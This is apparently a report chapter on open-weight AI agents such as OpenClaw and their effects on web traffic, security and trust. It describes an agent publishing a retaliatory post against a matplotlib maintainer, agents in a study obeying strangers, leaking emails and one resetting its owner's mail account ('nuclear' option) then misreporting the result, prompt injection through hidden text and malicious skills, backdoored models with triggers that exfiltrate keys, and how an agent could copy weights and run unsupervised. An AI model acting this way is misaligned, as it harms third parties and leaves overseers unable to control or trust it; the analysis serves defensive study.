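People who run an agent at home also have to maintain it themselves, and it can do damage even if they mean no harm. OpenClaw made such operators much more common. According to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*, earlier agent programs required people to write code, but anyone who could type a WhatsApp message could use OpenClaw. One of the project's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned that if you can't run a command line, it is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

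OpenClaw also works with closed models, so an accident with an OpenClaw agent is evidence against open weights only if a closed model would have behaved differently.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, turned it down. The library requires a human to take part in new code contributions, and Shambaugh had written up this task for beginners to learn from. Willison (2026) noted on 12 February that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's "prejudice". The post also accused him of "gatekeeping".

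In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered two explanations. A person might have told the agent to write the post or to retaliate against critics, or the behaviour might have come from the agent's "soul" file, a page of text describing its personality that OpenClaw adds to the model's input at every turn. The default file encourages the agent to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help. It also contains the line "This file is yours to evolve", and the agent can rewrite the file.

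The operator came forward anonymously later that month. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* includes a partial copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post, which quotes the operator's account. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and had asked the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, answer comments and keep a blog. When the agent mentioned a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack post or reading it before it appeared.

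By then the agent's instructions included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say which model had added or changed some of these lines. A commenter there thought this sounded like an excuse, and an anonymous operator has a reason to play down their own part. If the account is true, the agent was given a broad goal rather than a harmful one, with no limit on how to respond when somebody said no.

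Jack Luo, a computer science student, had a milder experience in the same month. He set up his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connect to websites for agents. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches.

Nobody can say whether open weights mattered in the matplotlib case, because the operator did not name the models. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* reports that the operator switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This gave the operator some of the privacy that downloaded weights provide. Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked on their websites. One reader replied that the post could have come from a request for an emotional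 response to discrimination, which a closed model might well write.

The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but left it running for six days after the post. GitHub could have suspended the agent's account. Each provider could have closed the operator's account, but the operator could then have moved to another provider. Shambaugh could only reject the code and publish his side of the story. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

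### Messages that redirect an agent

An agent can also go wrong by following instructions from the wrong person. The model receives the results from its tools in the same text as the operator's instructions. Suppose the museum website from the earlier example contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the visitor's last ten emails to a certain address. The operator does not see it, but the model reads it along with the opening hours and may return a tool call that sends the emails. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

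A stranger may not even need to hide the instruction. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent had an email account, access to a Discord group chat, and its own virtual machine, where it could run any command. Four agents used the open-weight Kimi K2.5 and two used the closed Claude Opus 4.6.

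| Agent | Model | What someone other than the owner asked for | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Kimi K2.5 | Keep a secret, then delete the email that contained it | Reset its email program and lost access to its mail, but the email stayed on the server |
| Ash | Kimi K2.5 | A list of recent emails, supposedly needed urgently | Returned 124 records, then the text of nine emails unrelated to that person |
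| Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | The owner's social security number, then the whole email containing it | Refused the first request but sent the email with the number in it |
| Mira and Doug | Claude Opus 4.6 | Run commands, list files and transfer data | Did most of it, but refused to hand over their configuration files |

Ash's reset is also a case of an agent pursuing a goal too far. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it offered to reset the whole account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It twice asked the person who wanted the email gone to confirm, but did not ask its owner. After the reset, it reported that it had deleted the secret, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website and had to set up the agent's mail again by hand.

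The Claude agents also obeyed strangers, so a closed model would not have been enough protection. But the study can't show which model was safer, because the agents had different owners and the researchers did not test them with the same requests. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures could happen, not to measure how often. They also list attacks that failed, including an attempt to redirect several agents with one broadcast message. All the models date from early 2026, and later ones may do better.

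The owners could stop these agents because they controlled the virtual machines. Isolating the agents in virtual machines also limited the damage, since OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach the owner's files and passwords. People who run Kimi themselves would have to install their own filter against injected instructions.

### OpenClaw's add-ons and repairs

Because a skill for OpenClaw is mainly written instructions, a harmful skill is a prompt injection that the operator installs. On 28 January 2026 Cisco reported that a skill its researchers tested, written by an outside developer, sent data out and injected instructions into the model's input without the user's knowledge. Cisco also found that the public collection of skills did not check submissions well enough to keep malicious ones out.

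Badly configured or exposed installations are another weakness. If an installation accepts connections from the internet without a proper password, whoever finds it may be able to use the email account and passwords its owner gave it access to. In March Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it.

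The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August. The new version is easier to install, which brings in less experienced operators. The next day, the technology news site The Register found that the program stored passwords unencrypted and that its new shared sessions did not separate users' files or network connections. A rival program, NanoClaw, runs each agent in a closed-off container from the start.

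Open weights have little to do with these faults. A skill that uses ordinary language to request a file can work with any model good enough to follow it, though some models may refuse more often. The operator can remove a bad skill, and the people who run the collection can delete it. The foundation could protect more users at once by turning the sandbox on by default.

### Models with a hidden trigger

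Open weights matter much more when someone has altered the model. An attacker can download a model, give it a backdoor and upload the result under a plausible name. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that begins only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An operator with no bad intentions may install the altered model and notice nothing.

In autumn 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the company then ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When the backdoor's trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's passwords and keys.

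A newer kind of model stores some of what it has learned in a large lookup table. A short run of words selects entries from the table, and a "gate", a number between 0 and 1, determines how strongly they affect the rest of the calculation. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, altered 0.019% of the numbers in one such model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, all in the part that reads from the table. They prepared a separate altered copy for each of two standard collections of requests. With a trigger present, the copies gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the requests in one collection and 64.0% in the other, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it.

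The researchers also tested the method on a very small model built for the purpose. The trigger worked 96.6% of the time, and the backdoor went off by mistake in 0.1% of cases. When they closed the gates, the success rate fell to 0.32% or less, which confirmed that the backdoor acted through the table. A user who compared only the main body of such a model with the original would find no change.

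Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep spent less than $100 and about an hour poisoning an open-weight model so that it wrote code with a serious flaw, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Ten doctored training examples were enough, and larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

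A tester can try only a sample of inputs. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in a row, from a vocabulary of 10,000, which allows 10,000³, or a trillion, possible sequences. A million test prompts with 100 different sequences each would cover at most 100 million of them, or one in 10,000. Sensible test questions would cover some common phrases, but an attacker can choose an unusual one.

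A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary office request. In a demonstration in Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, the phrase "summarize today's meetings" made the model try to collect passwords and send them to an outside address. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor in five open models that responds to a type of situation, so a tester has no fixed phrase to search for.

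Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo built a backdoor that is triggered by the length of the input. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that in one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email its contents to an outsider in 75% of trials. The user did not have to type anything unusual, and a test made up of short questions would never trigger it. As few as 90 training examples could plant the backdoor. When the researchers retrained the model on an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time, so a company cannot rely on its own retraining to remove a backdoor.

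Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a model by changing fewer than ten neurons, small units in the model's calculation, without any retraining. A new date could trigger it and make an agent download and run an attacker's program. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that advanced agents could spot the changes, but could do so reliably only by comparing the weights with the originals. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise users to check a cryptographic signature, which shows that a file is the one its developer published, but not that the developer's version is free of backdoors.

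A model's files can also hide instructions outside the weights. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* describes tests of one such attack on 18 models. The attack uses the template, the part of the package that arranges a user's text before the model receives it. Some older file formats can run a program as soon as someone loads the model, and attackers have used them to hide malicious code.

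Public weights let outsiders inspect a model for backdoors. In February Microsoft announced a scanner that extracts phrases a model may have memorised in training and checks them for signs that they trigger a backdoor. It needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model cannot use it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). The scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. It cannot prove that a model has no backdoors, because nobody can yet work out everything a model will do from its weights, as Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* explains.

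Most of the companies behind these experiments sell security products or advice, and their results show what is possible rather than what is common. Microsoft had not seen criminals use its neuron technique. An attacker could plant a backdoor in a closed model, but would have to work for the developer or break into its systems. With open weights, anyone can plant one in a copy and then only has to persuade people to download it.

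Hugging Face can delete a corrupted model from its site, but operators who already have a copy must protect themselves, which they can do without finding the trigger. In ProjectDiscovery's test, the model could leak the passwords only because the agent program let it read them. Microsoft recommends sandboxes, limits on outgoing connections and human approval before an agent runs a command.

### Moltbook and agents that influence one another

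Agents also read what other agents write. In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. It registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks.

That number is weak evidence of how agents behave when left alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a huge amount of "clearly human activity" on Moltbook that people passed off as impressive AI behaviour. In early February, journalists also reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Without the agent's logs, readers therefore can't tell whether a strange post on Moltbook came from an agent acting alone, an agent whose operator told it what to write, or a person pretending to be an agent.

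Shapira and colleagues had such logs for Ash. The day after the agent reset its email, its owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work" and claimed that it would refuse harmful requests even from people in authority. A human prompted the post, but the model supplied the wording and the flattering version of events. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. This accusation was also false, since the password's owner had asked for the deletion. The accuser's operator may have contributed to the accusation.

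Agents can change one another's behaviour because they save notes about what they read. If an agent reads a post urging it never to back down and copies the advice into its instruction file, that advice becomes part of the model's input from then on. The operator of MJ Rathbun connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumes its instructions drifted there. Nobody has shown that this led to the attack on Shambaugh. In the laboratory, Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe practices spread between agents, and saw agents pass on damaging claims. They also saw agents coordinate over a suspicious request for their configuration files, so agents can pass on caution too.

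Errors can spread in the same way without OpenClaw. The news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article that included quotes he never gave, and later admitted that AI had made them up. Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot invented them when it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI programs.

Two agents can also keep each other busy for no purpose. Shapira and colleagues tried to cause this by having agents relay each other's messages, and they list uncontrolled use of resources among the failures they saw. If two agents exchanged one message a minute and each message sent 20,000 tokens to the model, they would send 28.8 million tokens a day. That would cost about $58 a day with Kimi K3.1 Pro or $230 with Claude Fable 5.2, not counting the replies. An operator who pays a provider would eventually notice the charges, but someone running a small model at home would see only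 a higher electricity bill.

Moltbook's owner could shut down the site or remove an agent's account but could not stop the agent, and each operator can stop only their own agents. The exchanges between agents on Moltbook do not depend on open weights, since agents running on Claude, which is closed, and Kimi, which is open-weight, can read the same posts and save the same notes.

### Could an agent keep itself running?

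OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, even if nobody has sent it a message. An agent whose operator has lost interest can therefore keep running for as long as someone pays for the machine and the model. To run without anyone's help, it would need computing power, money, access to accounts and a model that nobody could take away.

| What the agent needs | With a closed model | With downloaded weights |
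|---|---|---|
| A model | An account, which the provider can close | A copy of the files |
| Computing power | A small machine, because the provider runs the model | Chips with enough memory for the weights |
| Money | Payment for tokens and the small machine | Rent for the chips, unless it hijacks them |
| Access | Logins for the provider and the machine | Logins for the machine |

Downloadable weights make it easier for an agent to copy itself and run independently. An agent that uses Claude can copy its notes and tools to another computer, but the copy still depends on an account with Anthropic or one of its partners. To become independent, it would have to steal the weights from a well-guarded company. An agent that uses Qwen can download Qwen's weights again.

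Copying a small model is quick. The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B is 13.5 gigabytes and takes 18 minutes to transfer at 100 megabits a second. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1,400 gigabytes and takes about 31 hours. Running the copies is harder. Qwen needs one chip, which costs $1,440 a month at $2 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's estimate for altering GLM-5.3. Kimi needs sixteen chips, so an agent would have to earn or steal about $23,000 a month to run it. A hosting company would sell the agent the same model for far less, but could also cut it off. Small models are therefore the easiest for an agent to keep running by itself, but they are also less capable.

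In February 2026 the agents in *Agents of Chaos* were far from fully autonomous. They needed a lot of human help even to open email accounts, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run because of bugs in OpenClaw. Even after an update fixed some of the bugs, they rarely planned work for themselves and usually asked their owners what to do next. Shapira and colleagues placed them at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, because they could carry out defined tasks but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. There were exceptions, such as one agent that set up an entire email service over several hours by comparing providers and correcting its own mistakes.

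Newer open models do better at gaining access. In the simulated attacks described earlier, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both moved from one machine to another. An agent with those skills might be able to take over computers instead of renting them. But in both tests, people supplied the goal and the computing power. Neither test required the model to earn money, install its own weights on a captured machine or stay hidden from the owner. An agent would have to do all of these repeatedly to keep running without an operator.

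The owner of a captured machine could stop the copy of the agent running on it, and a cloud company could shut down every copy on its own servers. But they would have to find the copies first, and the only signs might be a busy processor, an unexplained bill or odd network traffic.

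## How open agents affect web traffic, content and trust

Most agents read pages, fill in forms and send messages for their operators without ever capturing a machine. In large numbers, they can cause trouble even when each one behaves well. Many services work only because reading, writing, applying or complaining takes a person's time, and agents remove much of that effort. A council can offer a free complaints form because few residents will spend an evening on it. A newspaper can publish free articles because the people who read them also see the advertisements.

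### What 10,000 complaints cost

Suppose someone wants to send a council 10,000 complaints, each worded differently. For each one, the model reads 1,500 tokens of instructions and facts and writes 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the total is:

10,000 × (1,500 × $2 + 500 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $80

Submitting the complaints costs more than writing them, because an agent has to find the form, read it and fill in each field. If that takes 20 model calls, each with 10,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, it adds $0.44 per complaint. If people needed 15 minutes to write and submit each complaint, 10,000 complaints would take them 2,500 hours and cost $50,000 at $20 an hour.

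| Who does the work | Writing only | Writing and submitting |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $80 | $4,480 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | $80 | $4,480 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | $320 | $17,920 |
| People | | $50,000 |

A small open model would be even cheaper if it could handle the form. At MiMo-V2.5's price of $0.14 per million input tokens, the input for all 10,000 submissions would cost $280.

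The council's costs don't fall in the same way. If a clerk takes five minutes to read each complaint, the council pays for 833 hours of work, or about $16,700. It could have a model sort the complaints first, but it would still need someone to deal with the genuine ones.

An operator who runs a small open-weight model at home has no account that a provider could close. This matters more than the low cost, because closed models are cheap enough too.

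### Floods of reports to open-source projects

The best record of such a flood comes from open-source software. Strangers report security flaws to a project, and its maintainers, often volunteers, check each report. Some projects pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for confirmed flaws. Using K3.1 Pro, an agent can read 100,000 tokens of code and write a 3,000-token report for $0.23. At curl, a widely used program for transferring data, each false report took up between 30 minutes and three hours of the volunteers' time, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*.

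curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. For years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. At 5%, the team has to reject 19 reports for each real flaw, which takes between 9.5 and 57 hours.

Stenberg asked people to say whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts the next day. He stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

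The reports then improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April about 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, and they were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. Almost all showed signs of AI use. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, though he calls his poll unscientific.

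Good reports also take time to handle. By the time Stenberg wrote *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one a day, and he spent most of his working time checking them, writing fixes and explaining the flaws to users. He worried about his colleagues' health, and his wife worried about his. The repairs benefit curl's users, and no recent flaw had been more than moderately serious.

Other programmes were still receiving mostly bad reports. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty and promised an update in early 2027. Google said automated submissions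 were increasing and the "vast majority" were invalid, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012, because it said AI was upsetting the balance between finding flaws and repairing them, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The programme had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws. The pause also ended bug rewards at Node.js, a system for running web programs, because the project had no other funding for them, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

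Ending the rewards may explain part of curl's recovery, because people could no longer hope to be paid for a false report. But models also improved during those months, and curl's figures don't show how much each change contributed. curl had also received more bad reports than comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails, so it may have had more room to improve.

These floods are also weak evidence about open weights because, according to Stenberg, people rarely mention which model they used. Many reports probably came from people who asked a chatbot for help, whereas an agent produced the code and blog post in the matplotlib case.

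### AI personas in public debate

A person who controls many accounts can make an opinion look more popular than it is. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned that agents could make this tactic much more powerful.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as several agents that keep up identities or roles over time, share information, adjust to how people respond and pursue a common aim with some independence. One agent might play a nurse and another a retired soldier, and both could change their arguments when nobody replied. In a traditional botnet, many accounts repeat prepared messages. A person who uses a chatbot to write posts for ten accounts is running an AI-assisted campaign but not a swarm. The article, which applies the idea to Africa, finds that the components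 exist but that nobody has yet shown wide use of fully autonomous swarms.

*IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-run influence campaigns at scale without involving the public. A simulation can show that agents can coordinate, but not whether real voters would listen to them.

The campaigns investigators observed before the American midterm elections in November 2026 were less advanced. Cyabra, a company that sells social-media monitoring, examined 274,000 posts by 168,000 accounts that discussed six races between 31 August and 19 October. It classified about 19,300 accounts as fake or coordinated, based on signs such as simultaneous posts and repeated arguments. About one post in nine showed such signs, and in Georgia bots wrote a quarter of the replies to the candidates for governor, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. One account in Kansas had posted nearly 11,000 messages since April,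 sometimes several at exactly the same time, which a simple scheduling program could do without a language model.

Cyabra says people run some of the fake accounts themselves. It did not establish who was behind the networks, and it found no evidence that they changed anyone's vote. Real users still accounted for 99.8% of views on X.

A Russian campaign reached more people with older methods. In October a new account on X posted two fake videos about a Democratic candidate for the Senate. Fifteen accounts that a researcher identified as bots shared the post at once, and three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos about 12 hours later. That video had about 857,000 views within a day, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Researchers attribute the videos to a group they call Storm-1516, which typically films real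 actors and uses AI to change their faces. AI made the videos more convincing, but the campaign depended on popular accounts to spread them, not on a swarm of independent personas.

### How much of the web's traffic and text comes from machines

On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, reported that bots had overtaken people for the first time, making 57.5% of requests for web content. *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance*, by Shrivastava, also cites the network company Fastly, which recorded a rise of about 30% in AI-related requests between January and May. Both companies sell protection against bots. The number of requests is a poor measure of attention, since an agent may fetch hundreds of pages to answer a question for which a person would open two.

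Thales, which also sells bot protection, counted 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 as automated. It had already found more bot traffic than human traffic in 2023, three years before Cloudflare did, so the date when bots overtook people depends on whose customers are in the sample. Thales attributes 40% of all traffic to "bad" bots, but this includes bots it could not verify, according to Business Standard's *Bots dominate web traffic as AI reshapes online threat landscape*. A harmless personal agent that does not identify itself could therefore count as bad.

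AI accounts for only part of automated web traffic. 51Degrees, which sells software for identifying visitors' devices, attributes 13% of all web traffic to AI bots (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, found that agents made up 1.7% of AI traffic at the end of 2025, while programs that collect training data made up about two-thirds over the year, according to TechRadar's *AI-driven traffic is the fastest-growing category of internet traffic*. But HUMAN also found that agents' traffic had grown about eightyfold in a year.

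Machine-written text is harder to measure than traffic. A researcher could run a sample of new articles through an AI detector, but detectors make mistakes, particularly when a person has edited a model's draft. Even if half of all new articles were machine-written, those articles might make up much less than half of what people read.

None of these measurements separates agents on open weights from agents on closed services. HUMAN divides AI traffic by company. According to Kazlauskas (2026), in *Bots vs. Humans*, OpenAI accounts for about 69% of it, Meta 16% and Anthropic 11%, which leaves 4% for everyone else. These shares cover only traffic that HUMAN recognised as AI. If an agent runs Qwen on a home computer and opens pages in an ordinary browser, its traffic would probably look like its owner's. According to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026), Thales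 acknowledges that it sees only AI programs that declare themselves or that it can detect, and that attackers use self-hosted models that neither declare themselves nor are detected. The published figures therefore can't show whether open-weight agents account for a tiny or a substantial share of traffic.

### Who reads robots.txt

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) notes that the file relies on good faith, since it cannot block anyone, but cites earlier work in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta followed the rules. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, for example to train a model, while fetchers open a page because a user has just asked a question.

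In the autumn of 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues tested the fetchers that AI services use to request web pages (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). They set up two websites, put unique codes in the pages and asked AI services questions that only a visitor to those pages could answer. The sites' logs recorded each service's requests. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested the file. The file allowed everything, so no service broke a rule in this test, but a fetcher that never reads the file has no evident way to follow it. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a person starts the request.

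xAI's fetcher was also hard to recognise. It gave the name of an ordinary browser, typically sent six requests for one question, and used more than a thousand networks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's fetchers gave their own names and sent one request. None of the services waited when an overloaded site asked them to try again later.

Chen and colleagues tested commercial services, whose owners have a reputation to protect, but someone who runs an agent at home can switch off any robots.txt check in the software. Stricter rules do not seem to help either. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for agents, cites research in which crawlers obeyed stricter rules less often.

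DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Some owners may have let the bots in deliberately, since a shop that blocks every bot also disappears from AI assistants' recommendations.

### Signatures

Any program can claim to be Claude's fetcher or the Chrome browser. Web Bot Auth, a system that Cloudflare promotes, uses cryptography so that a site can check such a claim:

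1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. With each request, the agent sends that address, an expiry time and a signature, a number calculated from details of the request and the private key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone who holds the private key could have produced it.
4. The site then applies its own rule for that operator, which may be to admit, limit, charge or refuse the agent.

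A signature stops an impostor from using a trusted company's name, but it doesn't show that the agent is harmless. Site owners also have little reason to trust a key from an operator they have never heard of. An operator who wants to avoid the rules can send the agent's requests unsigned. Refusing every unsigned request would also block people whose browsers don't sign their requests.

Sites can also look for agents by their behaviour. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research showing that browsing agents behave differently enough from people to be recognisable, but that puzzles and similar challenges do not reliably stop them. An operator who has the agent's software can change its behaviour once a site starts detecting it.

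### Work and payment

A site can require a visitor's browser to do some computation on each visit instead of checking who the visitor is. In a proof-of-work system, the site sends the browser a random text. The browser must find a number that, combined with the text and put through a standard scrambling calculation, gives a result that begins with, say, five zeros. Each of the result's digits has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁵, or about a million, attempts on average. The site can check the answer with a single calculation.

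A phone making half a million attempts a second would need about two seconds to solve the puzzle. Solving it for a million pages on a rented processor of the same speed, at $0.05 an hour, would cost $29. That might matter to a crawler's operator who otherwise pays almost nothing per page. But an agent that reads a 5,000-token page with Kimi K3.1 Pro already costs its operator a cent in tokens, and the puzzle would add only about 0.3%. A puzzle hard enough to deter the agent would make the site unusable on an old phone.

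A website can greatly raise the price it charges crawlers without slowing anyone's phone. Cloudflare's "pay per crawl" answers a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler must agree to pay before it gets the page. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for consent and payment that covers agents. Chen and colleagues point out that a publisher paid for one visit cannot tell how many answers its page was used for, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of pages and use them to answer other users.

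An agent can avoid a fee on declared bots by posing as a person, but not a fee that everyone pays. A $1 fee on each of the 10,000 complaints would raise the sender's costs from $4,480 to $14,480, but every resident with a real problem would have to pay it too. Stenberg rejected a fee for reports to curl because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because some people with genuine findings would not pay.

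### Proof of personhood without a name

Personhood credentials are meant to let someone prove that they are a real person without revealing who they are. In a typical design, an issuer such as a passport office checks an applicant once, makes sure they don't already have a credential, and puts one on their phone. When a website requests proof, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without showing the credential itself. The proof includes a code that stays the same each time the person visits that site but differs on every other site. The site can therefore allow one account per person and keep out someone it has banned, but sites cannot track a person by comparing codes.

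Schroeder and colleagues recommend voluntary checks that protect privacy and systems that look for unlikely coordination between accounts, according to idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026). If a council required a credential and accepted one complaint per person, someone sending 10,000 complaints would need 10,000 credentials. If people rented out their credentials for $5 each, the complaints would cost more than $50,000, as they did before agents existed.

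A credential shows that an account belongs to a person, but not that the person wrote the message. Anyone can give their credential to their agent. That may be acceptable for complaints, where the aim is to stop one person from posing as thousands. A credential is less useful on a dating site, where people want to know who is typing. The issuer also gains power over who can take part, and people without the required documents may lose access.

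| Response | What a silent, self-run agent can do | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Ignore it | Nothing |
| Signed requests | Send no signature and pose as a browser | Nothing, unless the site refuses all unsigned visitors |
| Proof of work | Do the work at little cost | A short wait |
| Payment by declared bots | Pose as a person and pay nothing | Nothing |
| Payment by everyone | Pay or stay out | The same fee |
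| Personhood credential | Use its owner's, or one that someone lends, sells or loses | A check by an issuer |

Measures that require nothing of human visitors work only if the agent cooperates. To limit agents that don't identify themselves, a site has to use a measure that places demands on every visitor.

### Checked identities or personal agents

That could lead to a web where people log in to read a newspaper and show a credential to post a comment. Volunteers and small offices would receive fewer machine-written messages, and a fake crowd would be expensive to create. Publishers also have reason to want such barriers, because a newspaper that relies on advertising earns nothing from people who don't visit its site. In a Pew Research Center study that Chen and colleagues cite, people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link inside it only 1% of the time.

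The barriers would also favour large companies. Kazlauskas observes that three companies' bots make up most of the AI traffic a site can recognise. A busy site owner might approve those three and block the rest, which would shut out a hobbyist's agent however it behaved. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, one large network's default setting for newly registered sites already blocks bots it classifies as agents on pages with advertisements.

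Supporters of personal agents want websites to stay open to these agents because platforms already use software to influence customers. An online shop decides which products to show first and how hard it is to cancel a subscription. A customer's agent could compare every seller, ignore sponsored results and fill in the cancellation form. An agent running on open weights could do this without relying on an AI company that might steer its choices or withdraw the model. But a site has to serve all its customers' agents at once, and someone still has to pay for pages that only machines read.

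The two sides might agree on different rules for different pages. A site could let any agent read at a reasonable speed and require a credential only for posting or voting, where false numbers do the most harm. The reports curl received improved after it ended its rewards, without any identity checks, which suggests looking at incentives first.

### Amazon against Perplexity

American courts have begun to decide whether a company may block its customers' agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of entering customers' accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. It also said Perplexity had disguised the assistant as the Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction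 on its AI shopping bot*. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Amazon earns money from those advertisements and Perplexity from its assistant.

The case depends on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a federal judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken it. She barred the company from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order while it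 considered the case.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order against Perplexity's AI agents. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, because the user accesses Amazon's site and the assistant is only a tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says no appeals court had considered the question before and stresses that the holding depends on the facts presented. According to Retail Insight Network, the judges also thought the ban would hold back new technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

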